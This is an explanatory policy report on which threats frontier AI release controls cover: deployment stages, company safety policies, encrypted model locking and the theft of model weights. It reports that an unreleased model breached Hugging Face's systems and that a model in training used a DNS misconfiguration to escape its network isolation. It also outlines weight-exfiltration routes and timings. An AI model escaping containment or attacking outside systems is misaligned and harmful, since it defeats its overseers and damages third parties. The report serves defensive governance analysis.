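# Threats that frontier AI release controls cover and threats they leave open

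## What release controls are and the threats they are judged against

A release control is any rule, review or technical lock that a frontier AI model must pass before people outside its developer can use it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, and only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Release controls date back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps over about nine months, smallest version first, because it feared misuse of the full model. Today's controls include a company's own decision to launch and government testing, and there are proposals to encrypt a model so that it cannot run without an outsider's permission.

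Whether a release control can prevent a harm depends on when the harm happens. A fraudster who wants a chatbot's help has to wait for the launch, but before then a thief could copy the model off the company's servers or an employee could abuse it.

### From training to open weights

Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which encode what the model has learned. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model. Most developers therefore keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, so the developer can monitor requests, block a user or switch the model off.

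OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments that limit what the model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

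The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* divides the later part of this sequence more finely, into five classes of deployment. In an internal deployment, only Meta personnel can use the model. A limited deployment goes to a small set of vetted outside parties, and a controlled deployment goes to a small percentage of product users before the general launch. In a closed release, the model runs widely in Meta's products, but Meta keeps the weights. In an open release, Meta releases the weights.

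| Stage | Who can use the model | What a control can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Researchers | Cut the model off from the internet, monitor it, pause the run |
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Demand a review first, limit who uses the model and what it can reach |
| Partner access | Vetted outside organisations | Select the partners, restrict the purpose, withdraw access |
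| Public launch | Anyone with an account | Delay the launch, add refusals and filters, withdraw the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Refuse or delay the release beforehand |

Isolation and monitoring during training are safeguards, but they are not release controls because they don't determine who outside the company gets the model. Some models are also never released. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect a growing number of advanced systems to be used only by their developers, possibly for as long as they are in use, because a company that automates its own AI research gains more from keeping the system than from selling it. A model that is only ever used internally would not go through a launch review.

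### Four kinds of control

The most common control is the developer's own launch decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and its safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. At both companies, the people who decide work for the firm that stands to profit from the launch, and they may accept any remaining risk.

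A developer can also give only chosen partners access to a model. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into three parts: which group gets access, to which aspect of the model (its outputs, say, or its weights), and in what style (sending it requests, inspecting it, training it further). These distinctions are useful because "access" can mean very different things. For example, a security firm that can only send requests to a model with relaxed refusals has a powerful tool but can't copy the model and pass it on. Meta would consider this kind of arrangement for models with strong hacking abilities, giving software makers and open-source projects differential access so that defenders can find and repair weaknesses.

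In a government review, officials or a public institute examine the model before launch. The review may happen only because the developer asks for it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. Evaluators in a review like this can warn against a launch, but they could block it only if the review had legal force.

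The last kind is a cryptographic lock. Under a proposal called model locking, the training hardware would encrypt the weights, and the weights could run on other hardware only if an outside party granted a key.

### Why internal deployment differs from public use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives several reasons not to think of internal use as an early version of the public launch, with the same model and fewer users.

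The model used inside the company may differ from the public one. The public version is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Internally, researchers often work with a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with any request. Careful developers have good reason to build one, because a model's refusal to write an attack program doesn't show whether it could write one. Meta prepares refusal-free versions for its evaluations for this reason. Thorough testing before a release therefore tends to give staff access to an unrestricted copy.

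Internal systems can also have broader permissions. An outside user's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal system may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems. Staff with the right permissions can rewrite the standing instructions that govern its behaviour, and Kwon and Casper point out that an employee could make the system act harmfully this way, either on purpose or by writing a bad prompt. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and that this raises the risk.

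Internal use also lacks the outside scrutiny that follows a public launch, when users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing.

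How badly companies behave under these conditions is much less clear. Stix and colleagues concede that there is no public evidence either way on whether developers run their internal systems with minimal scrutiny. In the companies' favour, employees are known people with contracts, while public users may be anonymous. OpenAI also now reports that it monitors every internal deployment in which the model uses tools, which should catch a good deal. But this is the company's description of its own monitoring, so it does little to resolve the difficulty that Kwon and Casper raise.

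### What company safety policies cover

Many developers have published safety policies that set out which model abilities would alarm them and how they would respond. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of these policies and finds that nine companies set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft set both. Amazon, xAI and Naver set them only for deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only for development.

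The two commitments guard against different threats. According to METR, a halt to deployment keeps third parties from exploiting a dangerous ability, while a halt to development is for cases where merely having the model is hazardous, either because the company cannot yet protect the weights from theft or because researchers can detect and correct the fault only during training. For example, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, restricts deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary deployment safeguards and pauses further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot achieve the necessary security.

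OpenAI ties the distinction to the model's capability. Under the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that METR quotes, a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking or biology must have security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability must also have safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. Google DeepMind further distinguishes by type of risk. If a model could automate AI research, the company wants an approved safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before external launch and before large-scale internal use. For misuse risks, it asks for one only before external launch.

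Meta's policy explicitly counts internal use as deployment, but not all of its requirements apply to every type of deployment. Meta promises a public report for each closed or open release of a frontier model, but for internal use it promises only regular assessments, with a summary to the relevant authorities "as appropriate". Yet Meta expects loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system, to be about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind. It expects cyber and biological harm to come mostly from adversaries using models after release.

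The April 2026 version is also less strict than the one METR counted. At the highest risk level, the earlier policy required Meta to stop development. The new wording is "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". At the level below, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Meta commits to protecting the weights at the highest level only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commitment one level down doesn't have this qualification, which seems backwards.

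Companies sometimes halt development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. OpenAI said it paused because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability, and it concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

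### Threat models and the threats in question

A threat model describes who might cause harm, with what access, and by what route. It depends on how the AI model is released. When Meta tests the safeguards on a closed model, it considers an adversary who can only send requests and tries to trick the model into answering. For open weights, it also considers one who trains the model further until it stops refusing. A safeguard that is adequate against the first adversary can be worthless against the second.

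Company policies mostly name their threat models by subject, and METR finds that the most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Sorting threats by the route to harm is more useful for judging release controls, because a control acts on the route. A stolen model, for example, is outside the launch process whether the thief wants it for hacking or for biological weapons.

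| Threat | Who acts, and how | When it can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | An outsider or insider copies the weights out of the developer's systems without permission | During training |
| Unauthorised release | Someone, possibly the developer, makes the weights available outside without the required approval | During training |
| Unauthorised access | People without approval use a restricted model, without holding its weights | Once a restricted version is running |
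| Premature mass deployment | The developer opens the model to the public before testing its risks or preparing defences | At public launch |
| Internal misuse | The developer's staff or leaders use the model harmfully | As soon as staff can run it |
| Harm while under test | The model acts on systems outside the test through its tools or network connections | During training and testing |
| An equal model elsewhere | Another developer builds or releases a model with the same abilities | At any time |

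Three questions help to decide whether a given control covers a given threat.

A release control suits a threat well when the model must pass the control before the harm can occur. This is true by definition of premature mass deployment, so a launch review suits that threat. Most of the other threats can cause harm before the model reaches the control. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's launch review could not have prevented the breach, however strict it was, because the model had not reached it.

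Some controls act by physical means and others only by rule. A rule restrains only people who follow it. G42 acknowledges that its deployment safeguards assume nobody has breached the security of its development environment. Physical controls, such as encryption or the lack of a network connection, also restrain models and people who ignore rules, but they can fail if someone sets them up badly. IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI used a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to get around its network isolation and gain limited internet access. A physical control therefore deserves more confidence than a rule, but how much depends on how well it has been built.

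A developer can partly undo a failure if the model runs on its own servers. Anthropic's policy, in the 2025 version that METR quotes, provided for replacing a model that had inadequate safeguards with a less capable one, although this does nothing about an attack that the model has already helped with. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. Kembery and colleagues observe that a poor access decision made in one place then creates risks worldwide, indefinitely. The same is true of stolen weights if the thief passes them on.

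A company's release controls do not cover an equally capable model from another developer. That model does not have to pass the company's review or follow its rules, its locks do not apply, and the company cannot withdraw the model after release. For this reason, Kembery and colleagues see any access decision as raising the open question of whether people can already get a more powerful model in the same way. If they can, holding one model back may add very little safety.

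## Model locking: encrypted weights that need an outside party's key

Model locking would encrypt a model's weights and have an outside party hold the key, which would enforce the release decision even against people who ignore rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents it as part of a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments halt the training of dangerously powerful models. Model locking governs where a finished model can run, while most of the other technical controls in the set limit how much computation can go into a model.

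The idea rests on two longer works. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, sets out a general security system for AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys dozens of ways rival states could check each other's AI work, including encrypting weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them.

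### How the lock would work

Petrie and colleagues propose a system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small second processor called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it. The guarantee processor's software can also block work that breaks a set of rules.

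Each sealed unit has a public key and a private key. Any other unit can encrypt data with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclosure, can decrypt it. A frontier model is far too large for one chip, so developers spread its weights over thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The authorised chips would encrypt this data for one another, which would keep the model locked during training. Anyone who copied the traffic between them, or a backup on a disk, would have a file that no outside computer could run.

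The proposal has to let researchers train and test the model on these chips before any review, because reviewers can't judge the risks of a model that nobody has run. The developer would then apply to an oversight body, such as a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and the body would issue a key if it found the risks acceptable.

Al Ramiah and colleagues don't settle exactly what the key would permit. The body might authorise more sealed chips to decrypt the weights, for example in a customer's data centre. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. The customer could use the model privately but couldn't copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards. The permission could also be a licence that expires, which they consider the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, since the chip's owner could block an order to stop. Alternatively,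 the body might let the developer publish readable weights, after which the lock would no longer restrain anyone.

Locking does not affect a model trained on ordinary chips, so governments would have to require locking hardware for large or high-risk training runs, and auditors would visit training sites to confirm that developers were using it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose monitoring public releases, because a locked model that appeared without authorisation would prove a breach. However, nobody could recall the weights by then. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing unlocked ones.

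### A key split among five holders

If only one party holds the key, a single theft, bribe or order from a minister could open the lock. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that a more advanced scheme could require several parties to authorise a release jointly. They don't specify a method, so the example below illustrates one using secret sharing, a technique the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

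Suppose that the key is the number 5 and that any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a curve whose value at x = 0 is the key, with the other coefficients picked at random:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + x²

All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each holder receives the value of the curve at one point.

| Holder | f(x) before taking the remainder | Share |
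|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 23 | 6 |
| 4 | 33 | 16 |
| 5 | 45 | 11 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three holders can calculate its value at zero. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the formula is f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). Their shares give 27 − 45 + 6 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17.

Two holders can't narrow down the key by combining their shares. If holders 1 and 2 put theirs into the formula, they find that the key equals the third share minus 1. But the third share could be any of the 17 possible numbers, and each would give a different key. A real scheme uses numbers so large that guessing the key is hopeless.

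If an attacker has a 0.1 chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others, the chance of compromising exactly three of the five is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081. Adding the chances for four (0.00045) and five (0.00001) gives 0.00856. With a single holder, the chance would be 0.1, so splitting the key makes a successful attack nearly twelve times less likely.

This result depends heavily on the holders failing independently. If three of them are agencies of one government, a single court order or cabinet decision can compel all three. If there is a 0.05 chance that the government does this, the total risk rises to about 0.058, nearly seven times the earlier figure, even though each agency may guard its share as carefully as before. Holders in different countries can also fail together if they all store their shares on the same model of device and someone finds a flaw in it.

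The number of holders needed is also a trade-off between leaks and deadlock. The next table keeps the 0.1 chance of compromise and adds a 0.1 chance that each holder, again independently of the others, refuses a release that deserves approval.

| Holders needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker can open the lock | Chance that refusals keep it shut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.0005 |
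| 3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Petrie and colleagues describe a variant in which each government keeps its own signing key instead of a piece of a shared one, and a chip accepts a licence only if enough governments have signed it. The probabilities are the same, but nobody has to assemble a complete key in one place, where a thief could steal it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest splitting the model instead. One monitored data centre would hold a small but essential part of it, such as a single layer, so every use of the model elsewhere would need that centre's help. An oversight body could then withdraw its cooperation at any time, whereas it can't take back a key it has handed over. However, someone might train a replacement for the missing part.

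The figure of 0.009 applies only to the release decision, which is all the holders guard. The weights could still leak through the chips that run the tests, because those chips can already decrypt them and an attacker who breaks in doesn't need the holders. Control over the guarantee processor's software matters just as much, since an update could turn the encryption off. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore want the processor to accept an update only when enough of the parties named in advance approve it.

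### How close the hardware is

Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the research still needed will take one to five years, citing Scher and Thiergart. But the cited page gives that figure for a different measure, which is using tight security and continuous monitoring to keep weights inside the data centre where they were trained. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years for weights that only certain chips can decrypt, and two to five for the main flexHEG design. They assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. The years count from when a government begins that kind of effort, so the figures don't imply that locks will be ready by 2028.

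Once the research is done, existing chips still have to be replaced. Petrie and Aarne think it might take one to four years to build flexHEGs into all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers begin. If manufacturers began in late 2026, developers could keep training frontier models on unlocked chips until some time between 2030 and 2034.

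Petrie and Aarne want large-scale deployment by 2027, so they also consider quicker options. Engineers could fit a guarantee processor and an enclosure to existing machines, for example by replacing the component that connects a chip to the network. Such additions may be easier for an attacker to detach. Changing the firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, would be faster still, but it would rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has. Many chips check a cryptographic signature before they run any firmware. An attacker who replaces the firmware can disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check, which can make the check wrongly succeed if the chip has no defence against this.

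Physical attacks are a bigger problem for model locking than for many other uses of flexHEGs. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verifying what a chip has done, because the owner knows that cheating will be discovered. It isn't sufficient for protecting secret weights, because a thief would still have them after the tampering was discovered. Model locking therefore needs an enclosure that responds to tampering immediately. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an attempt to open the enclosure would erase the private key and could also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip. Scher and Thiergart think that encrypted weights are unlikely to withstand physical attacks on the chips without substantial hardening.

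Some of the components exist. Nvidia's H100 chips offer confidential computing, a form of hardware encryption, for work on a single chip, although Scher and Thiergart find it unclear how well this would resist a capable attacker. As of April 2025, it did not cover work spread over several chips, but Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Petrie and colleagues also report a prototype on existing hardware that hides the weights from the evaluator and the test from the developer. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on software that would provide a credible record of how a model was trained.

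Much of the remaining effort has gone into starting research. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, opened a funding round for work on the feasibility of flexHEGs. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend a publicly backed research programme with open results. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues still described flexHEGs as conceptual.

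A less ambitious arrangement may achieve much of the same result. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to track every running copy of a model is to hold its weights in a few monitored data centres that are secure even against the developer's own insiders. This requires heavy, early investment to reach the higher security levels that RAND, an American research institute, has defined for weights, but it doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips.

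### Which threats the lock covers

The table sets the lock against each of the threats. It assumes that the hardware works as intended and that the developer uses it.

| Threat | Must the model pass the lock first? | What does encryption prevent? | Can anyone undo a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Yes, before a thief can run it | Use of the copied file on other hardware | No |
| Unauthorised release | Yes | Publication of readable weights | No |
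| Unauthorised access | No | Nothing, because the intruder's requests go to authorised chips | Partly: the developer can cut off access |
| Premature mass deployment | Only if the launch needs other chips | Copies elsewhere, but not public access over the internet | Partly: the developer can withdraw the service |
| Internal misuse | No | Removal of the model, but not its use on site | Partly: the company can cut off access |
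| Harm while under test | No | Escape of a usable copy, but not actions through tools | Partly: the developer can stop the test |
| An equal model elsewhere | No | Nothing, unless its developer must also use a lock | No |

The case for model locking is strongest against theft and unauthorised release, but the encryption has to keep working for as long as the weights are dangerous. A thief can store an encrypted copy for years and decrypt it if a key leaks.

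Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect the lock to deter premature mass deployment. It would deter an open-weight release or a launch that needs more data centres, but not a launch from the chips that trained the model, since a cluster that can run a model for testers can also run it for the public. Limiting the cluster's network connection wouldn't help much because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, a link far too slow for large-scale training can still carry a model's text inputs and outputs.

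An oversight body could allow only a small number of chips to run the model before review. This would limit a premature launch but would be awkward to enforce, because reinforcement learning requires running the model repeatedly during training. The hardware would need to distinguish those runs from a service to customers.

During tests, encryption would stop a model from copying itself to an outside server in usable form, but not from attacking that server. A model like the one that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 could have done the same damage with encrypted weights, because encryption does not limit what a running model sends over a network. It also does not prevent distillation, in which another developer trains a model on the first model's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

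### Why internal misuse stays open

The developer's chips must be able to decrypt the weights, or nobody could test the model. An employee who wants to misuse the model therefore has the same access as one who wants to evaluate it. For example, a normal way to measure hacking ability is to ask the model to find a weakness in server software and write a program that exploits it. If the tester then runs that program against a real company, it is an attack, even though the chip has performed the same computation as in a legitimate test.

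When a chip searches for vulnerabilities, nothing in the computation shows whether the user intends to repair or exploit them, and Petrie and colleagues accept this as a limit on flexHEGs in general. The lock restricts where the model runs but doesn't control what people use it for.

Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking doesn't prevent misuse by the company that trained the model. They recommend combining it with controls that apply before the weights exist, such as caps on training compute.

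Model locking constrains the company's leaders least, because they decide which staff can use the authorised chips and for what. They may also have no reason to apply for a key. A company that used its best model only to automate its own research, as Stix and colleagues expect some to do, could keep the model locked indefinitely. A slow review might encourage this, because the company can only use the model internally while it waits.

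The lock still constrains an insider. An employee couldn't take a working copy home or sell one to a foreign government, and would have to use the model on chips that the company can monitor. FlexHEGs could also keep detailed logs of which chips had received the weights. The logs would help an investigator trace where the model had gone, but not learn why someone had used it.

### Hardware that runs only approved work

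One possible response is to restrict chips to approved jobs. In what Scher and Thiergart call workload approval, a verifier would examine and sign each computing job in advance, and a chip would run only jobs with a valid signature. An authority could also keep a list of permitted operations. For example, it might certify one named model for use on one type of server and supply the exact code. Scher and Thiergart estimate that either approach would take two to five years.

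Approval would require the developer to give up some secrecy and probably a lot of time. The verifier may need substantial access to the company's algorithms, which are among its most valuable secrets. Researchers also change their code constantly, and a change could require another approval. Petrie and Aarne list minimal disruption to development among their design goals, and job-by-job approval seems unlikely to meet that goal. They also guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be tolerable in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulation required it and 20 per cent with support at a high level.

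Even a strict approval system might not stop misuse. If the authority approves a job to run the model and answer questions, it has approved every question that staff might ask. It could also require a filter that checks each request and answer. But tests for dangerous abilities consist largely of harmful requests, and evaluators often need a helpful-only model, so a filter that stopped a malicious employee would stop the evaluators too. If the authority exempts testing, the employee can claim that the misuse is a test.

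The authority could restrict the exemption to a few chips with no network connection, monitored by an outside observer. This would be a real improvement, but most of the protection would then come from the isolation and the observer, and a developer could have both without model locking.

### The power of the key holders

Whoever can withhold a key can decide which companies may distribute their models. Petrie and colleagues warn that the people who set the rules for such chips could, with very few resources, exert great power over how the chips are used. A government might delay the key for a foreign competitor, demand changes to a model's answers on political subjects, or ask for private access in return for approval.

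The version by Al Ramiah and colleagues adds a further risk because it allows for an oversight body whose own chips can decrypt and run the model. That body would face the same problems of theft and internal misuse as the developer. A body that only signed permissions and never held readable weights would avoid these problems.

Petrie and colleagues defend the idea by arguing that if major states come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they will probably impose some oversight anyway. An open design that several countries can inspect and control might then be harder to abuse than the alternatives. This is reasonable, but it supports building the technology for such an emergency more than using it now.

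Petrie and colleagues also consider ways to limit the key holders' power. A chip could fall back on a baseline ruleset if its licence lapsed, so that its owner could always run small clusters or work that an authority had certified as safe. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline later, and a model's dangers may become apparent only long after its approval. David Dalrymple's original concept for flexHEGs went further by restricting what future rules could contain. Petrie and colleagues now think this is probably infeasible in early versions, partly because engineers would first need a precise formal definition of a backdoor. FlexHEGs that could only verify claims, not block anything, would give governments no new means of coercion, but they couldn't lock models either, because locking requires that someone be able to refuse permission.

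The most important protection, in their view, is requiring several major states to approve every rule. This would make it difficult for one state to use the system for its own political ends, but it would also let states obstruct one another. A government that distrusts the other holders will want a veto. If all five holders in the earlier example had a veto, and each wrongly refused a tenth of the time, they would block about two in every five deserving releases.

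## Theft of model weights

Hardware that can lock model weights is years away, so for now developers must rely on their own security to protect them. Holding a model back from release doesn't add to that protection, because the file stays on the same servers and the same employees can reach it.

The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside its developer before launch, according to Delaney and Acharya's *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). They argue that a foreign rival gains most by stealing a model during those months, because a rival that waits for the launch stays months behind. Stealing a model is also cheap compared with training one. They put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion, while a thief needs only enough chips to run the finished model.

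A longer hold gives thieves more time to steal the model before launch. If, for example, they have a 1 per cent chance of success each month, their chance of getting it before launch is about 3 per cent with a three-month hold and 11 per cent with a year-long one. The risk continues after launch, because the weights remain on the developer's servers and a public service gives attackers more ways in. But a thief who steals the model before launch has a model that nobody else outside the company has, including the people who would have to defend against it.

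Developers hold back some models indefinitely. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a model stronger than its public ones that it doesn't intend to release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions of this kind. The weights of each version need protection from theft for as long as a copy exists.

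### RAND's attack routes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), sets out what it would take to stop different kinds of thief. RAND concentrated on the weights partly because they are easier to guard than the ideas behind them, since an engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not terabytes of numbers.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, although they give the number as 31 in their conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and six were government specialists in information security. The team also searched published records for cases in which attackers had used each method. The team listed a method if it found such a case, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely.

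The result was 38 attack routes in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- misusing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around the main defences, for example to a less protected copy
- attacking AI software or copying a model through its outputs
- eavesdropping, or reaching networks that have no internet connection
- entering buildings or handling equipment
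- compromising suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting staff

A strong defence against one category of attack does little against the others. Even if a company has excellent network security, a thief can steal a spare copy of the weights left on a poorly guarded server.

Experts scored how feasible each route was, from 1 to 5, for five classes of attacker ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. The scores describe a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic security. A persistent attacker has better odds. For example, if each operation has a 5 per cent chance of success, twenty independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success. The scores are a rough average of opinion, and RAND did not measure any company's defences to produce them.

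RAND then defined a security level to match each class of attacker. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
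| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted software for working with the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

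Moving from SL2 to SL3 matters a great deal for the threats considered here because SL2 assumes that no insider is trying to steal the model. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5, the highest level, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. A company that meets the SL4 requirements on paper has therefore taken a reasonable set of precautions, but the experts who helped write those requirements would disagree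 about how likely they are to work.

### How fast the file can leave

The size of a frontier model gives its defenders an advantage because a thief needs time to send the weights over a network. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second (125 megabytes per second) and about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second.

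A thief who controls a machine inside the network might shrink the weights file by rounding each parameter to half a byte before sending the file out. The copy would lose some quality, but the transfer would be four times faster.

| Outgoing speed | Full file, 2 terabytes | Rounded file, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
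| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 5.8 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 58 days |

A limit on outgoing traffic slows the theft, which helps only if somebody is monitoring the connection. Otherwise, it just delays the thief by about three weeks. Suppose the security team has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the transfer on any given day. Its chance of noticing is about 2 per cent if the transfer takes 4.4 hours, and about 91 per cent if the limit stretches the transfer to 23 days.

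The limit also has to apply to total outgoing traffic. If ten connections may each send 1 megabyte per second, a thief who uses all ten can copy 2 terabytes in only 2.3 days. A limit on network traffic also doesn't prevent someone from copying the weights to a portable drive, since 2 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized one. This is why RAND's higher security levels also ban personal devices near the machines and require searches for unauthorised equipment.

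RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about these bandwidth limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views can be right, depending on how many people use the model. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token (a word or part of a word) and 50 tokens per second, each answer in progress needs about 200 bytes per second. Five hundred testers using the model at once would need 100 kilobytes per second, and a thief limited to that speed would take 231 days to copy the full weights file. A public service with a million simultaneous users needs 200 megabytes per second, at which speed a thief could copy the file in under three hours.

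A developer can restrict traffic most tightly before launch, when few people need answers from the model. Holding back a release extends the period in which only the company has the model, but strong isolation is also easiest during that period. Whether the company isolates the model that strongly depends on how it uses the model during the hold, because thousands of AI agents writing code and running experiments may need far more traffic than 500 human testers.

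### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis written before the summer of 2026, puts the security of frontier companies at broadly SL3, which would mean they can usually stop criminals and disgruntled employees but not state hackers. This is a general judgement, and the analysis doesn't rate companies individually. A year earlier, Delaney and Acharya thought it was impossible to say exactly where any company stood, although they found that Google described the security of its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with RAND SL2".

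Anthropic has published more detail about its security than most developers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* draws on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which describes limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that machines may run only approved programs. Both resemble SL4 measures. However, Anthropic enforces the bandwidth limit in its network, while the SL4 measure is a limit built into hardware. The difference matters when an intruder has taken over the network equipment and can change its settings.

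Anthropic doesn't claim to be safe from every state. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it commits to improving its preparedness "quickly and dramatically" and lists preventing model theft among its priorities. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's safety policy now requires protection against insiders, including the chief executive, and recommends SL4 for the industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the same policy, explains that Anthropic separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the industry because it may be unable to reach the higher levels alone, and that it cites RAND's judgement about SL5.

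Even SL4 could reasonably be considered too low. In a discussion of *The Checklist*, an essay about what AI safety will require, one commenter pointed out that SL4 is meant to withstand a state's routine attacks but not its top-priority ones. A model that could greatly accelerate AI research is the kind of target a state would make a top priority.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies start by securing the models they use internally. Any internal model that poses more risk than the company's best public one would get stronger protection, enough to stop at least the attackers that SL4 is designed to stop. This would cover helpful-only models, which a thief could use without having to remove refusals, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Because some internal variants never go through a dangerous-capability evaluation, companies would first inventory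 their models and automatically check each one. This order seems sensible because it bases security on what a thief could do with a model, regardless of whether the company plans to release it.

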